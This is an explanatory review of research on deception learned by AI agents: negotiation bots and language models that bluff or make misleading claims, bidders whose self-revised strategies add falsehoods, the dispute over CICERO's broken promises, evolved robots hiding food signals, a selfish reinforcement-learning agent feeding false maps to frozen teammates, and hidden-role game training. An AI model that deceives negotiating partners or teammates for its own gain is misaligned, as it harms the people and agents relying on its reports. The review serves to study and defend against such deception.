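Facebook wrote in its 2017 announcement that the feigned interest was "discovered by the bot" and that people use the tactic regularly. Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie* repeated a report by the news site Quartz that the researchers weren't sure whether the agent had learned the tactic from human hagglers or stumbled on it. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* treats the tactic as something dialogue agents learn from human negotiators.

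The system's design makes pure invention unlikely. Planning could choose only among messages the network proposed, and the network had learned to write by imitating people. When the imitation-only agent talked with itself, about three-quarters of its messages were word-for-word copies from the human data. During reward training, the researchers also trained the network on the human conversations again after every four updates.

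The agent didn't need examples of lying in its training data either. According to Lewis and colleagues, the people whose dialogues it learned from were generally honest. Someone who wants the books and the hats will ask for both, and an agent that wants only the hats can send the same sentence. The agent would then have learned the words by imitation, and reward would have favored using them when they were misleading.

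Nobody has tested this explanation. One could compare how often people, the imitation-only agent and the reward-trained agent asked for items worth nothing to them. If the rate were no higher after reward training, the tactic would have come from imitation. If it rose, reward would be the more likely cause, although one would still have to rule out that the agent had simply learned to ask for more of everything.

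### Language models that haggle over groceries

Newer language models were trained on far more human bargaining than Facebook's network was. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five of these models haggle as buyer and seller over goods such as rice, bananas and bottled water. Each agent had a reservation price, the limit beyond which it would do better to trade on the open market. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so any price between the two benefited both. The gap between the limits is the surplus, and the price determines how the buyer and seller split it.

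In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price offer at the same time. If the buyer offered at least as much as the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations both agents knew both limits, in some only one did, and in the rest each knew only its own and a range for the other's. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, then rated on a scale from 0 to 4 how honest the agents were about their own limits. It gave 0 for an outright lie, 1 for a misleading claim, and 2 for keeping quiet about anything that would hurt the agent's position.

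When only one agent knew both limits, it got less than half of the surplus with all five models, although it should have been able to take most of it. Informed sellers got between 28% and 42%, and informed buyers between 32% and 37%. Honesty doesn't explain these low shares, because the informed agents' honesty scores averaged only between 1.0 and 1.3.

One negotiation over a six-pack of water, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, shows how this could happen. The buyer could pay up to $4.88 and knew that the seller would profit from any price above $3.03, yet it opened at $3.50. The seller knew only that the buyer's limit was between $3.88 and $5.00, and it opened at $4.75. The buyer then claimed that most stores sold the water for well under $4, although its actual alternative cost $4.88. They settled at $4.10, almost exactly halfway between their opening offers, which gave the seller 58%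 of the surplus.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that informed agents made concessions when uninformed ones opened with ambitious offers, and that the informed agents' misleading claims weren't convincing enough to make up for those concessions. In the water negotiation, knowing the seller's limit seems to have made the buyer's first offer more moderate. The models weren't trained on this game, so its rewards can't explain their misleading claims, which probably came from earlier training on human text and other tasks.

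### Training a model on profit alone

The researchers next trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for honesty. They trained it as a buyer against an unchanged seller, then as a seller against an unchanged buyer, using two training methods, GRPO and CISPO. In both roles, the trained model knew both sides' limits.

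The table compares the trained and untrained models on the same negotiations. Prices and earnings are fractions of the surplus, and the price column includes only completed deals.

| Trained side and method | Change in price | Change in its earnings | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
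| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO raised prices the most but lost the most deals, so it gained less than the seller trained with GRPO. Its average price was above the buyer's limit, which means the typical buyer would have done better on the open market.

Profit and dishonesty rose together in these four cases, but not when neither side knew the other's limit, a condition the sellers hadn't trained in. There, the sellers' honesty scores fell even further, by 0.74 and 0.85, and their average earnings fell too. They had evidently learned a general habit of pushing hard, which they kept even where it cost them money.

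Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. In most conditions, prices moved in the seller's favor and the pair closed fewer deals. Every deal in this game creates value, so each missed deal lost value. When only the buyer knew both limits, the share of the surplus that the two sides captured together fell from 90% before training to 83% after CISPO training. The largest loss, 14 percentage points, came when a seller from this training faced an untrained buyer.

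The wording of the messages hardly changed in the one pair of examples the researchers print. Before training, the seller of a bag of salt wrote that it was happy to offer a fair price, and asked for $5.50. After self-play, the seller wrote that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties, and asked for $7.00. The buyer ended up paying $6.50, above its limit of $6.17. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the damage was in the offers rather than the language.

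The same example raises doubts about the honesty scores. The judge gave the first seller 2 and the second 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit, even though neither message mentions a limit. The words were nearly the same, so the judge may have been reacting to the higher price. If this happened often, part of the measured fall in honesty reflects more aggressive pricing, which would help explain why honesty scores and prices moved together. The researchers could check this by having the judge score the messages with the prices hidden.

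The untrained opponents were also easy to beat. In the example from before training, the buyer opened by offering $6.17, which was its limit. A seller could profit from such a buyer without deceiving it. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on profit produced harsher bargainers, but weaker evidence that deception earned the extra profit.

### Bidders that revise their own strategies

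Agents can also learn by rewriting their own instructions after each result, without any change to their networks. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in 50 contests for a client's business. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would need 21 days and the other would charge at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise everything the client wants.

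A language model, GPT-4o, played the client and chose between the bidders based only on their statements. Another copy, with access to the facts, counted false claims. After a session, the bidder learned whether it had won, analyzed why, and rewrote its strategy once. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose for all six models tested, from between 36% and 64% to between 48% and 78%. Win rates rose from at most 10% to between 20% and 48%.

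At least one falsehood appeared in 84% to 94% of sessions before the bidders revised anything and in 90% to 98% afterwards, so the revision increased deception that was already common. The rise in win rates is hard to interpret. The client had to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but in the single-round contests that supplied the "before" figures they add up to no more than 16%.

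Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace, but a single revision by one bidder can't establish that. Lying was also unusually safe because the client never learned whether the winner delivered, so it couldn't learn to distrust false promises. The client was instructed to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which favored promises that an honest bidder couldn't make.

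The researchers also encouraged some bidders to be honest and others to deceive. Strategies that the deception-guided bidders had developed in one contest worked better in nine new contests than those of the honesty-guided bidders. Two of the three models, Gemini and Qwen, won every new contest when guided to deceive, while Qwen won 67% when guided to be honest. Ying and colleagues infer that deception transfers to new situations more easily than honesty does.

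But all the bidders had explicit permission to deceive, and the "honest" ones still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. With two of the three models, the "honest" bidders made more false claims per session than bidders that revised their strategies without guidance, about 5.3 compared with 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this as showing that honest bidders need more intense rhetoric, but their measure counts false claims. The experiment compared two kinds of dishonest bidder, so it provides little evidence about how a truthful one would fare.

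### CICERO's promises

The best-known dispute about a negotiating agent's honesty concerns CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate in private, then submit their moves at the same time. Players need allies to advance, but promises aren't binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022 and scored more than twice the human average. According to Meta, players often preferred working with CICERO to working with other people.

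CICERO had a planning module that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. The language model learned from about 40,000 human games with dialogue. For each message, it received an "intent", which listed the moves that CICERO planned for itself and expected from the recipient. The researchers labeled the human messages with intents using a model trained only on cases where a lie detector had judged the player truthful. As a result, the language model learned to write what a sincere player with those plans would write.

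During play, the intent contained the move CICERO actually meant to make. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximized its honesty, at the risk of revealing an attack to its victim. Filters blocked messages that didn't fit the plan or would hurt CICERO's position, so it could still avoid mentioning an attack. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with its plan before filtering, compared with 83% for a version that didn't receive the intents. The researchers concluded that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to.

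Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023) after reading the records of CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany on a plan against England in the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this. In another game, CICERO went offline for a while and explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

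When Meta released CICERO, Mike Lewis, who had led the *Deal or No Deal?* experiment and also worked on CICERO, defended the system by saying that its messages always matched the moves it was planning at the time, but that it sometimes changed its plans. CICERO did recalculate its plan every time it sent or received a message, and nothing held it to an earlier promise. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because CICERO made its promise to England after planning the betrayal with Germany.

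The order of the messages makes the defense less plausible, but it doesn't prove that CICERO lied. The plan could in principle have changed before the message to England and changed back afterwards. We would need to know the intent behind that message to settle the question. If the intent included an attack on England, the promise was false when CICERO sent it, and the safeguard failed. If it included support for England, the promise matched the plan but was worth very little.

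The result for England would be the same in either case. A sender that intends to keep each promise only until its next calculation can be as damaging as a liar, because it leads trusting receivers toward false beliefs and gains when it breaks its word. It is less clear whether CICERO deceived in the stricter sense, because its language model learned by imitating people and received no reward for misleading anyone. Intents covered only moves in the game, so they did not constrain what CICERO said about itself. In the girlfriend story, it probably repeated the sort of excuse that human players give.

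The developers also favored honesty partly because it helped the agent win. Noam Brown, another of the developers, explained in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that early versions deceived more openly and played poorly. The team then filtered out "the most extreme forms of deception" because they weren't helpful. This suggests that blatant lying doesn't help against experienced players, even in a game known for betrayal, but it's still unclear whether breaking an occasional promise does.

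CICERO's victories don't answer that question either, because it may have won mainly through its moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an independent assessment, confirmed that CICERO can win most of its games but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. The assessment lists keeping messages and actions consistent among the abilities a true master of the game would still need.

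## Misleading messages among teammates that compete for resources

Teammates share a task and a communication channel. They are not on opposite sides from the start, as buyers and sellers are, but they may still compete for food, space or unexplored ground. A computer simulation of evolving robots shows how such competition can turn a helpful signal into a misleading one.

### Robots with blue lights

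In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed groups of ten simulated robots in a square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light that was visible from anywhere in the arena, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for each twentieth at the poison. Each robot could also, without penalty, switch on a blue light that the others could see. The food had room for only eight robots, and they sometimes pushed one another away from it, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

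Thirty genes set the connections in each robot's small neural network, and the robots didn't learn during their lives. The genes were random at first, and each new generation inherited its genes from successful robots, with some mutation and mixing. Evolution ran for 500 generations of 100 groups. Each group had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents were either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all the robots in the 20 best groups. The researchers ran each of the four combinations of group type and selection method 20 times, and ran each again with the blue lights disabled.

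In three of the four combinations, groups with working lights scored higher than groups without them. When the robots were clones and the best groups reproduced, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up mainly near the food, and robots in the other eight lit up mainly near the poison. Robots approached blue light in all 12 food-signaling runs and avoided it in seven of the eight others, so their responses nearly always fitted the signals. Groups that signaled near the food scored about 260 on average, compared with 197 for those that signaled near the poison. But no run switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations, because a change in either the signals or the responses would have stopped the code from working.

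When the robots were unrelated and the best individuals reproduced, the robots tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. Yet in 17 of those runs, they still tended to approach blue light. These groups scored lower than groups whose lights didn't work.

The difference is whether a robot's genes benefit when another robot eats. Clones carry the same genes, so those genes benefit equally whichever clone eats. Unrelated robots also benefit from helping each other if the group reproduces as a whole. If neither condition holds, a robot that guides another to the food only gains a competitor. Training learning agents on the sum of everyone's rewards aligns their interests in a similar way. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review, argues more generally that a swarm does better at its designer's task the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's.

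### Hiding the food

Floreano and colleagues suspected that the robots approached blue light, even though it tended to shine away from the food, because it had at first happened to be a useful guide. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this idea in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using unrelated robots that competed individually.

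In one experiment, the researchers made the robots flash their blue lights at random, with even odds of being lit at any moment. These flashes still carried information about where the food was, unlike random messages in the two-door game, because robots that found the food stayed there, and a crowd of flashing robots is brighter than an empty corner. Within about ten generations, the robots had evolved to approach blue light.

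In a second experiment, the genes controlled the lights as well. The robots again began by flashing at random, and blue light became a better guide to the food as more of them gathered there. Mitri and colleagues measured this with an index that is 0 if blue light gives no clue to the food's direction and 1 if it predicts the direction perfectly. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46. Robots that lit up near the food attracted competitors and left fewer descendants, so later generations stopped lighting up there. Signaling at random, as a babbling sender does, would not have kept the food secret, because the light of the robots gathered around it would still have shown where it was.

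Floreano and colleagues called the signals deceptive. A light far from the food does mislead a robot that has evolved to approach blue light, and the sender benefits from less crowding at the food. But the later experiment suggests that the robots were mainly concealing the food rather than luring others away from it. Their use of the light declined most steeply near the food, and after 500 generations they were still slightly attracted to blue light, which would be hard to explain if it usually led them away from the food. The index can't distinguish concealing from luring, because it would be just as high if the food always lay in the darkest direction.

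The information never disappeared completely. Mitri and colleagues explain this by feedback between signalling and response. When other robots respond strongly to blue light, lighting up at the food greatly lowers a robot's fitness, and selection quickly removes its genes. As fewer robots light up there, blue light becomes a worse guide to the food and the others respond to it less. Lighting up at the food then lowers fitness only slightly, so selection no longer removes every mutation that restores the habit. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

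The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Selection against lighting up near the food tended to be stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. When the researchers reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots lit up near the food a third less often, as the explanation predicts. But the light still provided as much information about where the food was, because the robots had also become better at finding it and more of them gathered there.

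Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, then varied relatedness in five steps, from groups of strangers to groups of clones, with individual selection throughout. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the food (a correlation of 0.58). For comparison, the researchers evolved robots that couldn't see blue light, so that no robot could gain or lose by emitting it. Among unrelated robots, the lights were less reliable when other robots could see them than when none could. Selection had therefore removed information that the lights would otherwise have carried, rather than merely failing to produce a useful signal.

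How often the robots used their lights had no significant correlation with relatedness. Counting signals would have missed the effect entirely.

### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

Senders and receivers evolved together in the robot experiments. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when only the sender can change.

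In the first task, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40% of which contain obstacles. An agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it moves into a cell that no agent has visited before. It can see nearby obstacles and a map of the cells it has covered, but not the cells the others have covered. It can avoid wasted trips if the others tell it where they have been.

The messages are lists of numbers rather than symbols. One part of an agent's neural network, the encoder, turns what the agent sees into a list. A second part combines this list with lists from other agents, received directly or through a chain of neighbors. A third part chooses a move. The researchers first trained a prosocial team, in which all six agents used the same network. This team averaged 67.1 points per agent with messages and 63.2 without them.

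Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member with an agent that had its own network and trained only on its own reward. They froze the networks of the other five. After each batch of games, the training program checked whether the selfish agent had received more or less reward than expected. It also calculated how a small change in the selfish agent's network would have altered the probability of each action by any of the six agents. The program then changed that network to make all these actions, including the teammates', more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Because the teammates' networks were frozen, the selfish agent could influence their choices only through what it sent them and where it moved.

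The training here uses learning signals similar to those in DIAL, which produced an honest code between the professor and the recruiter, but uses them to increase the sender's reward instead of the receiver's. The selfish agent received no reward for lying or for harming its teammates.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other tasks. In split coverage, only cells in the right half of the grid count, and the agents have to reach them through a single gap. In path planning, 16 agents in a smaller grid each try to reach their own goal. An agent earns 1 for every time step it spends at its goal, and two agents can't share a cell. The table gives the average score per agent.

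| Task and agents | Fully cooperative team | Selfish agent without messages | Selfish agent with messages | After teammates resumed learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: teammates | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage: selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage: teammates | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage: selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning: teammates | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
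| Path planning: selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

In the first task, messages more than doubled the selfish agent's score, from 45.5 to 103.7, while its teammates' scores fell from 67.1 to 45.6. Part of that fall came from losing a cooperative partner, since the teammates scored only 58.6 even when the selfish agent couldn't send messages. Its messages lowered each teammate's score by a further 13 points.

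Those losses add up to 65 points across five teammates, not much more than the 58.2 points the selfish agent gained, so the messages mostly moved reward from the teammates to the selfish agent. The messages were far more destructive in path planning, where fifteen teammates lost 19.1 points each, about 287 in total, while the selfish agent gained 19.9. An agent trained only on its own reward has no incentive to avoid causing such losses.

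### Decoding the messages

These scores show that the messages manipulated the teammates, who did worse than when the selfish agent was silent. The scores don't show whether the messages were false, because the selfish agent might have exploited a quirk in the teammates' networks with meaningless numbers.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder, a separate network that reconstructs what an agent saw from the message it sent. They trained it only on the cooperative agents, so it learned to interpret messages the way the team used them. The maps it reconstructed from the cooperative agents' new messages matched the ground those agents had covered, but the maps it reconstructed from the selfish agent's messages did not match the ground that agent had covered. In path planning, the selfish agent misreported its goal.

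A mismatch alone could mean that the selfish agent had switched to a code that the decoder couldn't read. But the frozen teammates couldn't learn a new code either, and a second decoder showed how the messages affected them. It reconstructed each agent's estimate of what the whole team had covered, after the agent had combined everyone's messages. The teammates' estimates became wrong when the selfish agent's messages were switched on. This probably benefits the selfish agent, because its teammates have little reason to visit ground that their estimates show as covered.

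The messages were deceptive because training had reinforced them for misleading the teammates to the selfish agent's benefit. The decoder evidence is mainly example maps, plus a score showing that the decoder was much less accurate on the selfish agent's messages. We can't tell from this evidence what share of the messages was false or which falsehoods did the most damage.

Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, reran the coverage task and added a comparison in which the selfish agent sent correct messages while still moving in its own interest. Its teammates did about as well as when it sent nothing, so most of the harm had come from the false messages rather than from the selfish agent's presence in the arena.

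### When the teammates can learn, and when nobody competes

Blumenkamp and Prorok next let the teammates resume training with the selfish agent still present. In the first task, the teammates' average score rose from 45.6 to 60.8, while the selfish agent's fell from 103.7 to 32.9, below the 45.5 it had earned without messages. The same happened in the other two tasks. The lies had worked only while the teammates interpreted messages as they had before training resumed.

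The teammates may have learned to ignore the selfish agent or to correct for its lies. We can't tell which from their scores. In the first task they scored 60.8, only slightly more than the 58.6 they scored when it was silent, and ignoring it would have had about the same effect as silence. The selfish agent's low score also suggests that they had become better at reaching new cells before it did.

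This is good evidence that receivers who learn can limit a liar's advantage, but only one side learned at a time. The sender first learned against fixed receivers, and the receivers then learned against a fixed sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both learn together for future work. In the evolved robots, where both sides did change, the result was a weak signal that most robots tried not to send, rather than stable deception or honesty.

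In the other control, the researchers removed the competition by dividing the grid with a wall and putting the selfish agent alone on one side, where it could still exchange messages with the team. Its messages now made no difference to anyone's score. When they put it on the same side as its teammates, in an otherwise similar grid, messages again helped it and hurt them. Self-interest therefore led to harmful messages only when the selfish agent was competing with its teammates for resources.

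The messages on the far side of the wall were not necessarily honest. The agent gained nothing from what the others believed, so training rewarded neither true messages nor false ones. A team that later began to rely on such an agent could find its messages uninformative.

### What freezing the teammates assumes

The frozen teammates are like a buyer that learned the word "good" from an honest seller and never updates. They had trained only with partners that used the same network and shared their rewards, so they had never received a false message, and being frozen, they could not learn to doubt one. In the first task, the selfish agent trained with them for 40 million time steps, twice as long as the whole team had trained.

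The deceptive agent also had an advantage because its training program could calculate how each number in a message would change a teammate's choice. This requires access to the inside of the teammate's network, which few real liars have. A sender without that access would have to learn by trial and error, as the seller did with its two words. It might eventually find the same lies, but the experiment doesn't show how long that would take.

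Deployed systems can come close to these conditions. Developers often train a network, test it and then leave it unchanged until the next update. If a fleet of delivery robots shared a fixed network and a competitor took control of one robot, the others would keep interpreting its messages the same way. Anyone with a copy of the network could practice against it in private and calculate the same learning signals that Blumenkamp and Prorok used. Retraining would help, but only after the fleet's performance had visibly dropped, and the competitor could then practice against the new version.

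The comparison is weaker if receivers can check a report before acting on it, or if they remember who misled them. Language models with fixed weights can still remember this to some extent, because earlier messages remain in the text they read. The problem remains, however. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies, among other risks, an agent that misreports privileged information to improve its own payoff. The agents that depend on the report then act on it, and the coordination can look successful from outside. A false coverage map works the same way, since the teammates still appear to be exploring efficiently.

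### Learning whom to trust

Receivers don't have to wait for retraining if they can judge messages as they arrive. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), each agent compared the reports of nearby agents, whose views overlap, and gave less weight to any that didn't fit the rest. This reduced the harm to almost nothing except when the liar was very well informed about the defense. A sender that knows exactly how receivers detect lies can tell the largest lie that will pass. The method also can't do much when only one agent can see the fact being reported, as in the sender-receiver game.

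Piazza and Behzadan instead compared messages with behavior. Each agent predicts what it would do if it saw what a teammate claims to see, and compares this with what the teammate does. If the two repeatedly differ, the agent trusts the teammate less and becomes less likely to use its messages. In the coverage task, this worked without further training, even after the teammates had relearned their code. A filter for unusual messages stopped working at that point because the team's honest messages had become unusual. The behavioral check assumes that honest teammates would all act alike in the same situation, and that a liar's actions won't match its messages.

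Agents can also learn distrust from reward. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), Fung, Hailes and colleagues had a network of agents try to agree on a correct value while some members always reported the wrong one. The others learned which neighbors to ignore, and they reached the right value more often than agents that trusted everyone. The faulty members had no goals and never adapted, so they were easier to handle than a selfish teammate would be. None of these three methods makes honesty more rewarding than lying, or has agents reason about who has a motive to lie, as players in hidden-role games must.

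Two of the studies report excessive suspicion as a side effect. Fung and colleagues' agents distrusted many reliable neighbors, and Piazza and Behzadan's agents were more likely to reject an honest teammate than to accept the liar. The harm this does depends on how useful the messages are. Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative team scored only 3.9 points per agent lower without messages in the first coverage task, so excessive suspicion would do little harm there. In split coverage, losing messages lowered the team's score by 14 points per agent, slightly more than the selfish agent's lies did.

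## Hidden roles and the learning of suspicion

In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, Avalon or Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest. These impostors know who is on which side. The majority have to find out, usually by discussion and a vote, and they know from the start that somebody has a reason to lie. An impostor must mislead the others about its identity. Where it walks and whom it follows can reveal its role as easily as what it says, so it can deceive or get caught without sending a message.

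### A bonus for being misread

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game without messages. Six soldiers walk around a grid and can shoot. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and shoot the general, and a neutral green soldier harvests trees. Red can see which team any nearby soldier belongs to, but the others can't, even when that soldier is a teammate.

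How much an action reveals depends on what the onlookers know. If red shoots at the general, a blue soldier will recognize an enemy only if it knows that the general is there. The researchers therefore trained each agent to predict what the others believed about it, and what they would expect it to do if it were red, green or blue. From these predictions, an agent can estimate how an action would change another player's belief in its true role:

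ρ = (probability of the action given the true role) / (probability of the action overall)

The red agent received a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes its true role look less likely. Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a stranger is red. A red soldier would walk toward the trees with probability 0.1, and anyone else with probability 0.35. The overall probability of walking toward the trees is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.3, so ρ is 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3. If the stranger is red and walks toward the trees, the blue soldier's belief falls to 0.07 and the red agent receives a bonus of about 1.1.

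Blue soldiers gave the players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when facing red agents trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when facing red agents trained without it. The researchers calculated that a blue soldier that ignored its observations and used only the number of players on each team would have scored 0.659. Neither comparison is conclusive, because there were only four training runs of each kind and the margins of error are about ±0.08.

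The bonus also raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, where a win scores 10, running out of time scores 5 and a loss scores −10. Aitchison and colleagues don't report win rates, but these scores imply that red avoided losing in 6% to 9% of games without the bonus and 14% to 19% with it. Red agents trained only to win didn't learn to deceive. Either disguise helped little in this game, or trial and error rarely found a disguise that worked.

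### A buyer, a seller and Bayes' rule

Theory of mind is reasoning about what others believe and want. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that do this to different depths and seek only their ordinary reward. A buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer buys one. The buyer earns the value it places on each fruit, minus the distance walked or the price paid, and the seller earns the price. The buyer's first choice is a message about its tastes, but it isn't cheap talk, because walking reduces the buyer's reward.

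A naive buyer takes whatever is best for it at each step. A trusting seller assumes that every buyer is naive. A scheming buyer plans on the assumption that the seller is trusting, and a skeptical seller assumes that the buyer is scheming.

Suppose half of all buyers value an apple at 9 and an orange at 1, and the other half do the reverse. The apple is 2 steps away and the orange is 8. An apple lover would gain 7 from the apple and lose 7 on the orange, so it always takes the apple. An orange lover would lose 1 on the apple and gain 1 from the orange. This is close enough that a naive orange lover, which sometimes makes mistakes, takes the apple a quarter of the time. When a trusting seller sees a buyer take the apple, Bayes' rule gives

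P(apple lover | took apple) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

Suppose the seller can price the two fruits at 8 and 2, in either order, or at 5 each. It charges 8 for the apple and 2 for the orange because it expects to earn 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, compared with 5 from equal prices. If the buyer had taken the orange, the seller would have been sure of the buyer's taste and charged 8 for the orange.

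A scheming buyer that loves oranges can work this out. If it takes the orange, it earns 1 now and 1 later. If it takes the apple, it loses 1 now but then buys a 9-point orange for 2, for a total of 6. So it always takes the apple. This choice is deceptive because it lowers the probability the seller assigns to the buyer's true taste from 0.5 to 0.2, and the buyer profits from the seller's mistake.

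A skeptical seller knows that both kinds of buyer now take the apple:

P(apple lover | took apple) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The choice has become uninformative, just as the word "good" did once the other seller applied it to every item.

| Seller | Prices after the buyer takes the apple (apple, orange) | Orange lover's total if it takes the apple | Orange lover's total if it takes the orange |
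|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 8, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Skeptical | 5, 5 | 3 | 2 |

A buyer that reasons one step further, and expects the skeptical seller, still does slightly better by taking the apple. But this choice now only hides the buyer's taste, without creating a false belief. In the full simulations, where a fruit could be worth anything from 0 to 10, Alon and colleagues found that this buyer was similarly constrained. It acted much like the scheming buyer and could add only small ruses of its own, mainly when the two fruits were about equally far away.

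These buyers misled the seller without a bonus for doing so, whereas the red soldier needed one. But the buyers didn't have to discover deception by trial and error, because each calculated its best choice from an exact model of a seller that reasons one step less than it does. The simulations therefore show when deception is advantageous, but not whether a learning agent would discover it.

### When suspicion is misplaced

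Skepticism lowers the seller's earnings when the buyers are in fact naive. The skeptical seller earns 5 from a buyer that takes the apple, while a trusting seller would average 6.8.

In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) examined such mismatches in a 12-round bargaining game. In each round a proposer offers a share of one unit of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Some simple proposers offer random amounts. Others open with nothing and raise the offer after each refusal, so a responder that recognizes them can hold out for more. A scheming proposer opens with 0.1 to 0.4 to look random. The responder concludes that refusing is pointless, and the proposer then makes the smallest offer the responder will take.

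A responder that expects this trick sees through it and earns more against schemers. But it needs five rounds on average, rather than two, to recognize a proposer that really is random. It also does worse against the simple proposers that respond to refusals. Their low opening offers don't fit its idea of a schemer, so it decides they are random and accepts their offers. Since it rarely refuses, it never discovers that refusing would have worked. Alon and colleagues liken this to paranoia, though the responder loses more by believing that nothing will influence its partner than by believing that its partner is scheming.

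### Teaching language models to accuse and to listen

In Among Us, crewmates do chores around a spaceship while impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to play a text version with four crewmates and one impostor. Winning was a poor training signal on its own, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose. Crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards came to vote for every player with equal probability.

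The researchers added two training signals. For listening, they asked each crewmate between messages whom it would vote for, and trained it toward the right answer. For speaking, they rewarded a crewmate by the change its message caused in

B = the sum, over living crewmates, of the probability each gives to the true impostor

An impostor received the same reward with the sign reversed, so it gained by lowering B.

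With both the listening and speaking signals, crewmates won twice as often as with the game's rewards alone, and most of the improvement came from listening. After several rounds in which impostors trained against them, the crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games. The impostors learned to talk like crewmates and accuse someone else, which sometimes worked because crewmates who hadn't seen the killing tended to support other players' claims. Untrained impostors did the same to a lesser extent, so the reward strengthened a habit that the language model already had.

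When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes found a way to win without discussing anything. They printed blank lines on their turns and then voted out whoever spoke, which worked because the impostor didn't know to stay silent. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but any impostor that learned to keep quiet would have defeated it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's network fixed, so that the team couldn't settle on a private code.

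Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also found that training on wins and losses alone was unstable across six hidden-role games. More specific rewards worked better, including for deception. In a version of Werewolf, they trained models to play the Minion, who knows the werewolf and wins with it. The Minion chose an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. All five models improved at this, by 2% to 29%. The models they deceived were fixed and couldn't become more suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage would last.

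One role did improve from wins and losses alone. In Avalon, the Assassin's side can still win after losing the main contest if the Assassin correctly names Merlin, a special player on the other side. The trained Assassin learned to focus on that guess and to give short, agreeable replies throughout the game rather than try to persuade other players. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to a reward closely tied to a single skill, reading other players.

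### Do impostors lie or hedge?

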